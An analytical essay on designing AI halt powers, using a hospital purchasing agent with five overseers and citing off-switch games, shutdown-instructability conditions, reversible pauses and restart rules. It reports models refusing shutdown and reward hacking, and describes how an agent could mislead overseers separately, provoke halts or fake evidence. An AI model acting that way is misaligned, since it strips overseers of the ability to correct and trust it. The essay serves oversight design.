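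The rule changes how much the agent must give up to manipulate its overseers, but not whether it wants to. Suppose the fact-discovering agent has five overseers and will give up at most 50 facts to get the outcome it prefers. Influencing each overseer takes time in which it could have discovered 15 facts. To prevent a halt, it would have to influence all five and give up 75 facts, so it wouldn't try. It would try to cause a halt, because it could do that by influencing one overseer and giving up 15. The rule would no longer deter the agent from preventing a halt if one misleading log entry could influence every overseer, or if the agent were patient enough to give up 75 facts.

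### Why uncertainty favors deferring

Thornley's theorems take the agent's preferences as given. Another approach is to make the AI unsure what people want, so that it has a reason to let them decide. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this in 2017 as the off-switch game:

1. The AI considers an action whose value to a human it doesn't know.
2. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of zero. Or it can wait for the human.
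3. If it waits, the human, who knows the action's value, either lets it act or switches it off.

The AI and the human receive the same payoff. Suppose the purchasing agent gives an unusual order a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −15. Acting at once is worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 on average. Waiting is worth 7 on average, because the human will approve the order if it is good and block it if it is bad. The agent does better by waiting because the human has information it lacks. If the agent were certain the order was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

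A human who makes mistakes is less worth waiting for. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 4.5e, which is better than acting only if e is below 39%. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive a general condition for the case where the AI's uncertainty follows a normal distribution. The AI waits as long as

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

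Here μ is the AI's average estimate of the action's value, σ measures how uncertain it is about that value, and β measures how erratically the human chooses. The AI is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain, and less willing when the human is more erratic.

The single-overseer rule weakens the AI's incentive to wait for its overseers' decision, because an AI that wants good orders to go ahead has less reason to consult people who will probably block them by mistake. If each of the five overseers can block the order, and each independently makes the wrong choice with probability e, a good order goes ahead only if all five approve it. Waiting is then worth 7(1 − e)⁵ − 4.5e⁵. The AI stops waiting once e exceeds about 19%, compared with 39% for one human and about 44% for a majority vote of the five. This extension to five overseers is also an inference.

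### When the AI knows things its overseers don't

In the original game the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a human asks an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI's code is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows which. The payoffs for running the code are as follows:

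| Human's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the human can't tell whether it has old or new code. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an average payoff of 1. Both do better if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, which raises the average to 1.75. The AI then bypasses a rational human even though both want the same thing.

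If the AI could tell the human which code it had, it could always wait, and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or letting the AI send more kinds of message without telling her everything, can make the AI wait less often. In a variant with three system versions, the AI always waits when the human knows only the first digit of the version number. When she knows the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking.

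All this assumes that waiting has no downside. The hospitals' agent could lose a delivery while five people read a message, which gives it another reason to go ahead. The overseers also know different things, so the finance officer might already know a fact that would reassure the pharmacist. Unless the agent can tell all of them what it knows, one poorly informed overseer could block a good order.

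### Several AIs, or several humans

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether AIs that would each defer to a human when alone still do so together. Their game has more than one AI but only one overseer. In one example, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 to the firm and the other's to be worth −0.48. If the other campaign is off, each agent slightly prefers waiting for the manager (worth 0.49) to launching at once (worth 0.48).

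Together, both agents bypass the manager. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so the result is a weighted average of the two. Once the first agent expects the second to launch, launching is worth −0.10 to it and waiting −0.18, because if it waits, the manager might stop its campaign and leave only the other one running. The second agent reasons the same way. Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents still defer when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, but that they can fail to defer otherwise. The hospitals could have this problem if they gave purchasing and deliveries to separate agents.

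Agrawal and colleagues leave games with several overseers to future work. Anyone modeling such a game would have to specify what each overseer values and can see, how the overseers' orders combine, and whether the AI can talk to them separately. The modeler would also have to choose whose payoff the AI pursues, since there is no longer one human whose payoff it can share.

Suppose an order is worth +3 to each of four overseers and −5 to the pharmacist, and the AI pursues the total, +7. If it already knows these values, her halt gives it no new information, and it would achieve a higher total by bypassing her. Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to defer only if the human's decision might change its estimate. When overseers are known to disagree about values, something else has to make the AI obey a lone halt, such as a controller that cuts off its access.

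### A party content with the default

One design puts a similar conflict inside a single AI. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) describes John Wentworth and David Lorell's proposal for an AI made of two subagents, one pursuing its original goal and the other pursuing shutdown. Each can veto any action, and if they don't agree, the AI takes a default action.

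The obvious default is for the AI to do nothing. If the shutdown subagent is satisfied with that, it will veto every other action and the AI will never do any work. The designers therefore have to make some other action better than the default for both subagents.

A.H. treats the arrangement as a bargaining problem and argues that bargaining does not make the AI safe to shut down. Wentworth replied that this version omits the part meant to stop the AI from manipulating the button, in which each subagent plans as though the AI's actions cannot affect whether someone presses it. The objection about the default applies with or without that part.

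Human vetoes have the same problem. Suppose the regulator's inspector takes the blame if the purchasing agent harms a patient but gets no credit for deliveries that arrive on time. The inspector would be better off with the agent stopped, whatever it does. The hospitals could make the inspector share responsibility for shortages that a halt causes, but that would also make the inspector slower to order a justified halt. Before giving anyone a veto, the hospitals should ask whether that person has anything to lose if the agent never runs.

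### AIs that seek shutdown

An entire AI could have the shutdown subagent's goal. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of being helpful, an idea Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have also explored. The AI works in a deliberately weak sandbox (a restricted computing environment) inside a much stronger one, and a button between the two shuts it down. An AI with dangerous abilities could break out of the weak sandbox and would press the button at once. A less capable AI couldn't reach the button, so it would pursue its secondary goal of being helpful.

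Conitzer acknowledges that this requires strong assumptions. Designers must anticipate every dangerous ability, and those abilities must not appear in sudden large jumps. The AI must go straight for the button. People must then not build stronger systems, although they will be tempted to strengthen the weak sandbox and try again.

An AI that wants to be halted can achieve this more easily under the single-overseer rule, because it only has to persuade the most anxious overseer. Conitzer regards the ability to manipulate people as dangerous, and would also let an AI use that ability to escape the weak sandbox. But alarming one nervous person out of five may take little skill, so even a harmless AI might get itself halted before doing any useful work.

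A more serious danger is that the AI will misbehave to provoke a halt. If the purchasing agent wants the pharmacist to stop it, ordering large amounts of a sedative might work better than asking. She would be right to halt it, but the rule would have given it a reason to place the order. Requiring a second overseer to approve the halt would make provocation less reliable, but it might also lead the agent to do something worse.

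Conitzer also describes a version in which people promise to shut the AI down once it has done a reasonable job. That gives the AI a reason to work only if it can't get one overseer to shut it down sooner. The single-overseer rule is therefore a poor match for AIs designed to seek shutdown.

### What counts as inappropriate influence

An acceptable AI would neither prevent a justified halt nor provoke an unnecessary one. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt call an AI shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

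- Obedience: it shuts down, along with any subagents, whenever the human asks.
- Vigilance: it ensures that the human asks whenever, given what she knows, stopping has a better expected result than continuing.
- Caution: shutting it down does no harm on average.

An AI that meets all three conditions provably does the human no harm on average. If caution were not required, the purchasing agent could let stocks run so low that no sensible overseer would dare to stop it, and the agent would still count as obedient.

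If the overseers have the same aims, the single-overseer rule makes it easier for them to be vigilant, because only one of them has to ask for a halt. A pharmacist can watch for dangerous drugs and a finance officer for fraud. If halting required unanimity, each would have to recognize both.

Carey and Everitt write that an AI must not "inappropriately influence" the human's decision to stop it. Their conditions rule out using threats or deception to avoid shutdown but allow some manipulation. An AI could influence a person's mood or her other instructions, as long as it did enough good to compensate. It could also manipulate her into being vigilant. The conditions are defined for a particular human and a particular interaction, so an AI that meets them with the pharmacist may fail them with the finance officer.

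There is another gap when the agent talks to each overseer separately. Suppose it tells the pharmacist that it is buying a large amount of a sedative but doesn't mention that the supplier is new, and tells the finance officer about the new supplier but not the amount. Each fact alone might have an innocent explanation, but together they would justify a halt. Neither overseer would order one, yet both could count as vigilant because vigilance is defined by what each overseer knows.

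To prevent this, the agent would have to give every overseer any fact relevant to a halt, whether or not they ask. It should not make private offers, or tell one overseer what another thinks unless the listener can verify it. The hospitals could enforce much of this by letting all five read everything the agent tells any of them. As with the vendor's log, they would still need other sources to check that record.

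Carey and Everitt examined three earlier designs and found that none always makes an AI shutdown instructable. One of them, utility indifference, gives the AI a compensating reward when a shutdown request arrives, so it gains nothing by encouraging or discouraging the request. The hospitals could tie that reward to the overseers' combined order. The AI would then have no reason to care how many overseers objected, but it would also have no reason to keep them well informed.

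### Whether current models obey

Current models usually stop when told to, but not always, as Biyani and colleagues found in the ShutdownMod tests described earlier. Agrawal and colleagues cite other experiments in which agents built on language models refused to shut down so that they could finish a task, sometimes despite explicit instructions.

A refusal doesn't prove that a model is weighing its future in the way Thornley's theorems describe. The model may simply have learned to finish what it starts. Conitzer mentions an older experiment in which game-playing agents trained to seek novelty avoided dying. Death only sent them back to the beginning of the game, but the beginning had become too familiar to them.

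The ShutdownMod tests named one trusted operator, so they don't show what a model does when one overseer orders a halt and four tell it to continue. Before relying on the rule, the hospitals could test this by sending their agent conflicting orders during harmless tasks. They could also let it talk to each overseer separately and compare what it tells them.

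## When one person's halt should be reversible

If the agent obeys the pharmacist's order, the hospitals have a stopped system and five people who still disagree. Somebody has to decide who can restart the system, on what evidence and how soon. The stakes of those decisions depend on what the halt has already destroyed.

### What each kind of halt destroys

Overseers have options between pausing an agent and terminating it. They can revoke its access, so that other computers no longer accept its credentials, or roll it back, which returns the agent or its records to an earlier saved version.

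| Kind of halt | What the hospitals lose | How they undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Time, and any deadline that passes meanwhile | Resume the agent |
| Revoking access | Orders the agent was in the middle of placing | Issue new credentials, supplier by supplier |
| Rolling back | All work since the saved version, good and bad | Redo the work, unless someone kept a copy |
| Termination | The agent, its working state and perhaps the evidence | Rebuild it, if they can |

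A rollback discards completed training, whereas a freeze only delays further training. Anthropic used both kinds of halt on its own training in 2026. In February, it rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In April, it froze some of its training environments. Perez notes that Anthropic disclosed neither halt until August.

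Designers can make even a deletion reversible for a while. Perez suggests that the law require a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effects, for example by keeping deleted data recoverable. If the controller responded to a deletion order by taking the purchasing agent offline at once but erasing it only after seven days, the order would work as a pause for the first week. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would also keep some shutdowns reversible by requiring companies to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and records of its operation.

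### One order to pause, several to terminate

The main reason to let one overseer act alone is speed. Once the agent has stopped buying, however, waiting for a second signature no longer gives it time to do harm. Letting one person also delete the agent would add little protection, and the hospitals could permanently lose it through a single mistake.

In the earlier model, each of five overseers raises a false alarm on 2% of safe days, so one of them halts the agent by mistake about every ten safe days. If every halt terminated the agent, it would last about ten days. Requiring two overseers to order a halt would extend that to about 260 days, and requiring three to about 35 years, provided the overseers judge independently.

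This division of powers causes a problem when a pause destroys something irreplaceable. Suppose another agent controls an incubator holding tissue from a patient who has since died, so nobody can collect more. A two-hour pause would kill the tissue. The agent would resume perfectly afterward, but the research would be over. The hospitals should therefore classify each order by what it destroys, whatever the button is called.

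One overseer might still be allowed to cut that agent's outside access while it keeps the incubator running. If this would not remove the danger, the hospitals have to weigh the danger against the value of the tissue. Under the earlier figures, with five overseers and one dangerous day in a hundred, acting on one order is better than requiring two only if a missed halt would do at least 119 times as much harm as losing the tissue. A dangerous infection escaping from the laboratory might do that much harm, but a spoiled batch of ordinary samples would not.

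Other systems may be too dangerous to leave intact. As long as a copy exists of a model that can design pathogens, somebody could steal it or start it again. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, q the chance per hour that a dangerous system gets loose despite the pause, and W the number of hours before a second overseer responds. L is the harm if it gets loose, and R is the cost of replacing a system that turns out to have been safe. If the second overseer would judge correctly, terminating the system without waiting is better only when

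p × q × W × L > (1 − p) × R

Suppose p is 23%, as it was for a single alarm that nobody else had checked, W is 3, L is 1,000,000 units and R is 5,000. Then q has to be above about 0.56% per hour, or one chance in 180. A system that likely to escape needs a stronger pause. Its operators could disconnect it from every network and encrypt its weights with a key split among the overseers. Deleting the system would destroy evidence, and would not help if another copy survived.

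An exception that lets one person delete a system therefore makes sense only where no stronger pause is possible and deletion would remove the danger. A developer should decide in advance which systems qualify, because an overseer frightened enough to want a system deleted is badly placed to judge whether it qualifies.

### Who can restart the agent

If any one overseer can restart the agent, one may keep halting it while another keeps restarting it. Suppose a colleague restarts it one minute after each halt, and the pharmacist takes ten minutes to notice and halt it again. The agent then runs for ten minutes out of every eleven, and each cycle may leave another order half placed.

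If all five must agree to a restart, the pharmacist can keep the agent off forever by withholding her agreement. If a majority is enough, her halt buys time to investigate, after which three colleagues can restart the agent over her objection. The choice again involves two kinds of error. Suppose that after a review, each overseer has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous agent and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a safe one. If they judge independently, the results are as follows:

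| Approvals needed to restart | Dangerous agent restarted | Safe agent kept off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83% | Almost never |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 23% |

Requiring four approvals looks like a good compromise on these figures. The pharmacist can't keep the agent off by herself, but she can if just one colleague shares her doubts. If all five rely on the vendor's log, the extra approval is worth much less.

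If her colleagues could vote immediately to restart the agent, her halt would be pointless. In the original case, the other four had already looked at the records and wanted the agent to continue, so they could have restarted it within a minute. The restart rule therefore needs either a minimum pause or a task to be finished before the vote, such as phoning the supplier and asking an outside pharmacist about the dose.

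If ending a halt requires a fixed number of approvals, the person who ordered it should have a vote, even though she has already taken a side. When three approvals are needed, a refusal from her has the same effect as an empty seat, because neither counts toward the three. Her vote matters only if she has changed her mind and wants to approve. Excluding her would therefore remove her chance to concede without making it any easier for the others to restart the agent.

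Letting the pharmacist lift her own halt alone would correct honest mistakes faster. According to *Pool Role Permissions*, documentation from the blockchain exchange Balancer, each pool of customers' money can have a manager who may pause and unpause it, and the exchange's voters can always do either as well. But if one person can lift a halt, an extortionist or a persuasive AI has only that person to win over. The pharmacist could instead withdraw her order at any time, with the agent restarting only after one other overseer confirms that it is fit to run.

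### Locks and reset buttons

US Occupational Safety and Health Administration rules give the person who stops a machine much more control. A worker who services a machine fastens her own lock to its power switch, and normally only she may remove it. When a crew does the work, each member attaches a lock, and the machine stays off until every lock is off. If a worker leaves with her lock still in place, her employer may have it removed under a written procedure. The employer must confirm that she is off site before the lock is removed, make reasonable efforts to contact her, and ensure that she knows about the removal before she resumes work there.

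That veto is reasonable because the lock indicates that someone may be inside the machine, and she knows best whether she is out. The veto also ends when the job does. The pharmacist's halt usually rests on a judgment that other people can check, so it should not get the same protection. An engineer who halts the agent while repairing its database is more like the worker, and nobody should restart the agent until he has finished. The duty to contact an absent worker is worth copying for every halt, because an overseer who comes back on shift believing the agent is still off may not be watching it.

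Machinery law also separates releasing a stop from starting the machine. Under the European Union's Machinery Directive, disengaging an emergency stop "must not restart the machinery but only permit restarting." A vote to lift the pharmacist's halt should likewise only make a restart possible. Someone would then check for duplicate orders, missed deadlines and expired credentials before starting the agent. If the inspector has also ordered a halt, the inspector's halt should stay in force after the pharmacist's is lifted.

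### Evidence that the agent did not write

Aviation regulators usually ask whether a repair has removed the danger. The Federal Aviation Administration set no return date when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. It lifted the order 20 months later, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. In 2013, it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents, then let flights resume once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. Perez points out that neither aircraft's return depended on completing the accident investigation.

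The hospitals could similarly cap sedative orders and restart the agent before they fully understood why it had placed the earlier ones. This is safe only if the cap would prevent harm under each plausible explanation. If the agent had misread a shortage notice, the cap would probably be enough. If it was pursuing a goal that nobody had given it, the next dangerous order might be for a different drug.

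An AI can also influence the evidence about itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by Perez, warns that future AI systems may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be good at "deception, manipulation and obfuscation of evidence." The policy calls for very high evidentiary standards. Perez replies that a high standard is a poor safeguard against a system that can obscure the evidence, and he is right if the standard only requires more material from the same source.

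Suppose the overseers put the chance of danger at 23%, and the agent's log contains a sensible explanation for the purchases. If a safe agent would leave such an explanation 95% of the time and a deceptive agent 90% of the time, reading it lowers the chance of danger only to 22%. Someone then phones an independent wholesaler, who confirms that a shortage is coming. If that would happen 95% of the time when the purchases are sensible and 10% of the time when they are not, the chance of danger falls to 3%. The call is much stronger evidence than the explanation, which a deceptive agent could have written almost as easily as a safe one.

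A pause helps here because the agent can't argue for its restart while it is off. The reviewers should work from invoices, bank records and copies of the logs that the agent could not alter, and use its account only for suggestions about what to check. They should also find out whether the agent sent the pharmacist the message that alarmed her, since it may have been trying to cause the halt. Any test before a restart also needs protection from the agent's influence. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had set out to evade the automated scorer that graded them, so a good score would have been weak evidence that they were safe.

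### The staged return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's two withdrawn models came back in stages in the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the export controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on July 1, with the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but far fewer users, so it could return earlier with restricted access.

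The halt had followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says its new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at a Commerce Department center tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the restart came with a drawback for users. Anthropic's account is not an independent assessment, since the company wanted its models back online.

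The government both ordered the halt and decided when to lift it, like a worker who removes her own lock. Perez says the restoration happened in steps and depended on evidence. That evidence covered one technique and could not rule out others. Anthropic says complete resistance to such techniques is probably impossible, so a rule requiring it before restart would have kept Fable 5 offline permanently.

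The company is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a technique by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. With an agreed scale, both sides could know in advance which findings justify a halt and how much a repair has to achieve.

The hospitals could restart their own agent in stages, letting it buy gloves and bandages first, then ordinary medicines, and finally controlled drugs. Each stage would need its own test, because a week of buying gloves without a mistake would be little reason to trust the agent with sedatives.

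### How the length of a halt sets its cost

Suppose each of n overseers orders false halts at an average rate r, and each halt lasts for a time T. The system runs for 1/(nr) on average before somebody halts it, then stays off for T. The fraction of time it runs is therefore about

1 / (1 + nrT)

This leaves out justified halts and assumes that nobody orders another halt while the system is off. The table compares five overseers who each order one false halt every ten months with the more anxious overseers of the earlier model, who together order one about every ten days.

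| Length of each halt | Time running, one false halt per overseer every ten months | Time running, one false halt every ten days in all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 99.7% | 98% |
| 3 days | 95% | 77% |
| 30 days | 67% | 25% |

Because n, r and T are multiplied together, cutting halts from three days to one saves as much running time as preventing two-thirds of the false alarms. Shortening halts is also easier to arrange, and it doesn't require any overseer to suppress a doubt. A hospital that worries about false halts should therefore try to speed up its reviews before it removes anyone from the list.

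The length of a halt can determine whether the single-overseer rule is right. Suppose a missed halt does as much harm as 120 days without the agent, and each day offline does equal harm. A missed halt then does 720 times as much harm as a four-hour false halt. This is above the earlier threshold of 119, so acting on one order is better. If false halts last three days, the ratio is only 40, and requiring two orders is better. This comparison assumes that a four-hour review would detect a real danger. If the halt ends before anyone finds the problem, it only postpones the harm.

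### Limits that rise with authority

A halt can expire at a set time or last until somebody clears it. These differ most when nobody acts. A halt that expires lets the system run again, so the hospitals are protected if an overseer orders a halt and disappears. One that must be cleared protects them from colleagues who would ignore the warning and wait for the halt to expire.

American courts put a time limit on orders issued after a judge has heard only one side. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the other side if sworn facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury would occur before that side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also describe any attempt to give notice and explain why the court should not require it. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for a similar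 period for good cause or the restrained party agrees to a longer extension. The restrained party can also ask the court to lift the order after giving the applicant two days' notice. To block the activity for longer, the applicant normally needs a preliminary injunction, which the court cannot issue without notice to the other side.

The hospitals could do the same by letting an overseer's halt take effect immediately but expire soon. They need the time limit even more, because someone seeking a restraining order must first persuade a judge, whereas the pharmacist can order a halt without persuading anyone.

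Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, applies a similar idea to the software that runs traffic signals, power grids and public buildings. The proposal has three levels:

| Who can intervene | On what grounds | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
| Municipal controller | Measures of fairness, accessibility or service cross an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
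| Civic board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

Engineers must log each stop for review, and the board's holds require public notice and a plan to reduce the harm. An override replaces the system with a simpler, already tested policy, such as fixed traffic-light timings with a walk signal in every cycle.

Mushkani simulated these fallback policies with synthetic data. In the traffic case, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose by 6 seconds. In the power case, the total shortfall stayed the same, but customers with medical or accessibility needs, who had been losing 5.6 times as large a share of their electricity as other customers, now lost 0.7 times as large a share. The results support having a good fallback, but they do not test whether four hours is the right limit for an engineer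 or whether a board would use its authority well.

Rising limits can still allow long halts while keeping the agent running most of the time. Suppose 89% of the hospitals' false halts end within four hours, a second overseer extends 10% of them to three days, and an outside board extends 1% to thirty days. The average false halt then lasts about 18 hours. The agent runs about 99% of the time with the calmer overseers and 93% with the anxious ones, and the hospitals can keep it off for a month when they need to.

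Environmental law has a comparable limit. The US Clean Air Act lets the regulator issue an emergency order for up to sixty days when going to court first is not practicable. Perez proposes a general version for AI. Each halt order would state its reasons, the conditions for resuming, and who could certify that those conditions had been met. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act would not make orders expire, but a company could ask the government to reconsider. The government would have to decide within five days, and a federal appeals court could then review the order.

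### When the power to pause expires

The exchange Balancer limited how long anyone held the power to pause it, rather than how long a pause could last. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* explains that the exchange's second version could be paused only during its first three months, after which nobody, including its developers, could stop it. Customers could still withdraw their money during a pause, so an unwarranted pause would have done them limited harm.

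*Payload PR*, a later proposal to voters at the exchange Balancer, reported that the six-month window for pausing one kind of pool had expired, and that being able to pause all such pools would have prevented every loss in a hack the previous year. It proposed a four-year window for new pools, but this could not reopen the windows of pools already in use.

In the November 2025 attack described earlier, Balancer could pause its newer pools but not its older ones. Rekt's *Balancer*, an article in a newsletter about crypto thefts, reports that emergency controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that every newer pool that could be paused was frozen a minute later. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) put the total loss at about $128 million.

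This is an unusually direct comparison of stopping powers because the same team faced the same attack with different windows. But the reports do not divide the loss between the newer and older pools, so it is unclear how much a longer window would have saved. The older pools had also gone longest without trouble. An organization that lets a stopping power lapse after a quiet period is assuming that old systems have no undiscovered flaws.

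Lido's *Circuit breaker* describes a design for another blockchain protocol, in which anyone who can order a pause must check in at regular intervals or lose the authority to do so. Each pause must also last between a fixed minimum and maximum time. The hospitals could ask each overseer to confirm every month that she still has her key and is still watching. An overseer who had resigned would drop off the list, while the power itself would last as long as the agent. The check-ins would not remove a hostile overseer, because she would keep confirming.

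### Closing the renewal loophole

A four-hour limit does little if the same overseer can order another halt as soon as the first one ends. The objector who thinks no hospital should let software buy drugs could keep the agent off permanently with six orders a day.

Governments have used the same loophole. When the US Interior Department replaced its blocked ban on deepwater drilling with a similar one, the trial court held it in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the finding because the injunction covered only the original order. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, which the country has repeatedly renewed since 1948. Other legal provisions may depend on the declaration, which gives the government a reason to keep renewing it. A long halt at the hospitals could create a similar incentive if they hired temporary buyers whose jobs depended on keeping the agent off.

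Lido has also used a pause that works only once. Lido's *GateSeal* describes a panic button that stops a set of programs for a limited time, giving the protocol's voters the several days they may need to decide what to do. The button eventually expires even if nobody presses it. Allowing only one press closes the loophole completely, but a false alarm uses up the protection until someone installs a new button.

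The hospitals could instead limit how long each overseer can keep the agent off alone, for example to 12 hours in any seven days. After that, her halts would need a second signature. A hostile overseer could then stop the agent for at most about 7% of the time, and an honest one would rarely need the second signature. In the earlier model, an honest overseer orders about nine halts a year. If each lasts four hours and they fall at random, she would need a fourth within seven days about once in 150 years. She would reach an annual cap on the number of halts much sooner, as the earlier example of three a year showed.

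Real dangers are not spread randomly over time, though, and a recurring fault could use up the pharmacist's 12 hours in a single day. She would then have to persuade one colleague, which reduces protection, but her colleagues would already have had half a day to check the agent themselves. A saboteur could also save his hours for the nights when stocks are lowest, so a time limit does not replace spare stock.

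### When a halt should not lapse

Time alone provides no evidence that a system is safe. If the pharmacist's halt lapses after four hours in which everyone else was asleep, the chance of danger is still 23%, as it was when she raised the alarm. A halt should therefore never lapse before someone other than the person who ordered it has examined the reason for it.

It should also stay in force, however long that takes, in any of these conditions:

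- Someone has confirmed a grave danger, and nobody has shown that a repair removes it.
- The agent, or a party that wants it restarted, may have altered or withheld the evidence.
- Restarting would itself be dangerous, because work is half finished or a person is still repairing the system.

The overseer who halted the agent should not decide whether a condition holds, since she could then keep the agent off forever by declaring that the evidence looked suspicious. A second overseer or the outside reviewer should have to confirm that it does and set a date to review the halt. The agent would not restart automatically on that date, so the people who want it running would no longer gain from delay and would have a reason to cooperate with the investigation.

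These conditions can conflict with the needs of people who depend on the system. If the wards are running out of medicine and nobody has reached the wholesaler, restarting the agent could kill someone, and so could leaving it off. The hospitals could use a fallback like those in the city proposal. If the four hours pass without a review, the controller could let staff place urgent orders by hand and let the agent prepare routine ones for a person to approve, while the agent's access to controlled drugs stayed revoked.
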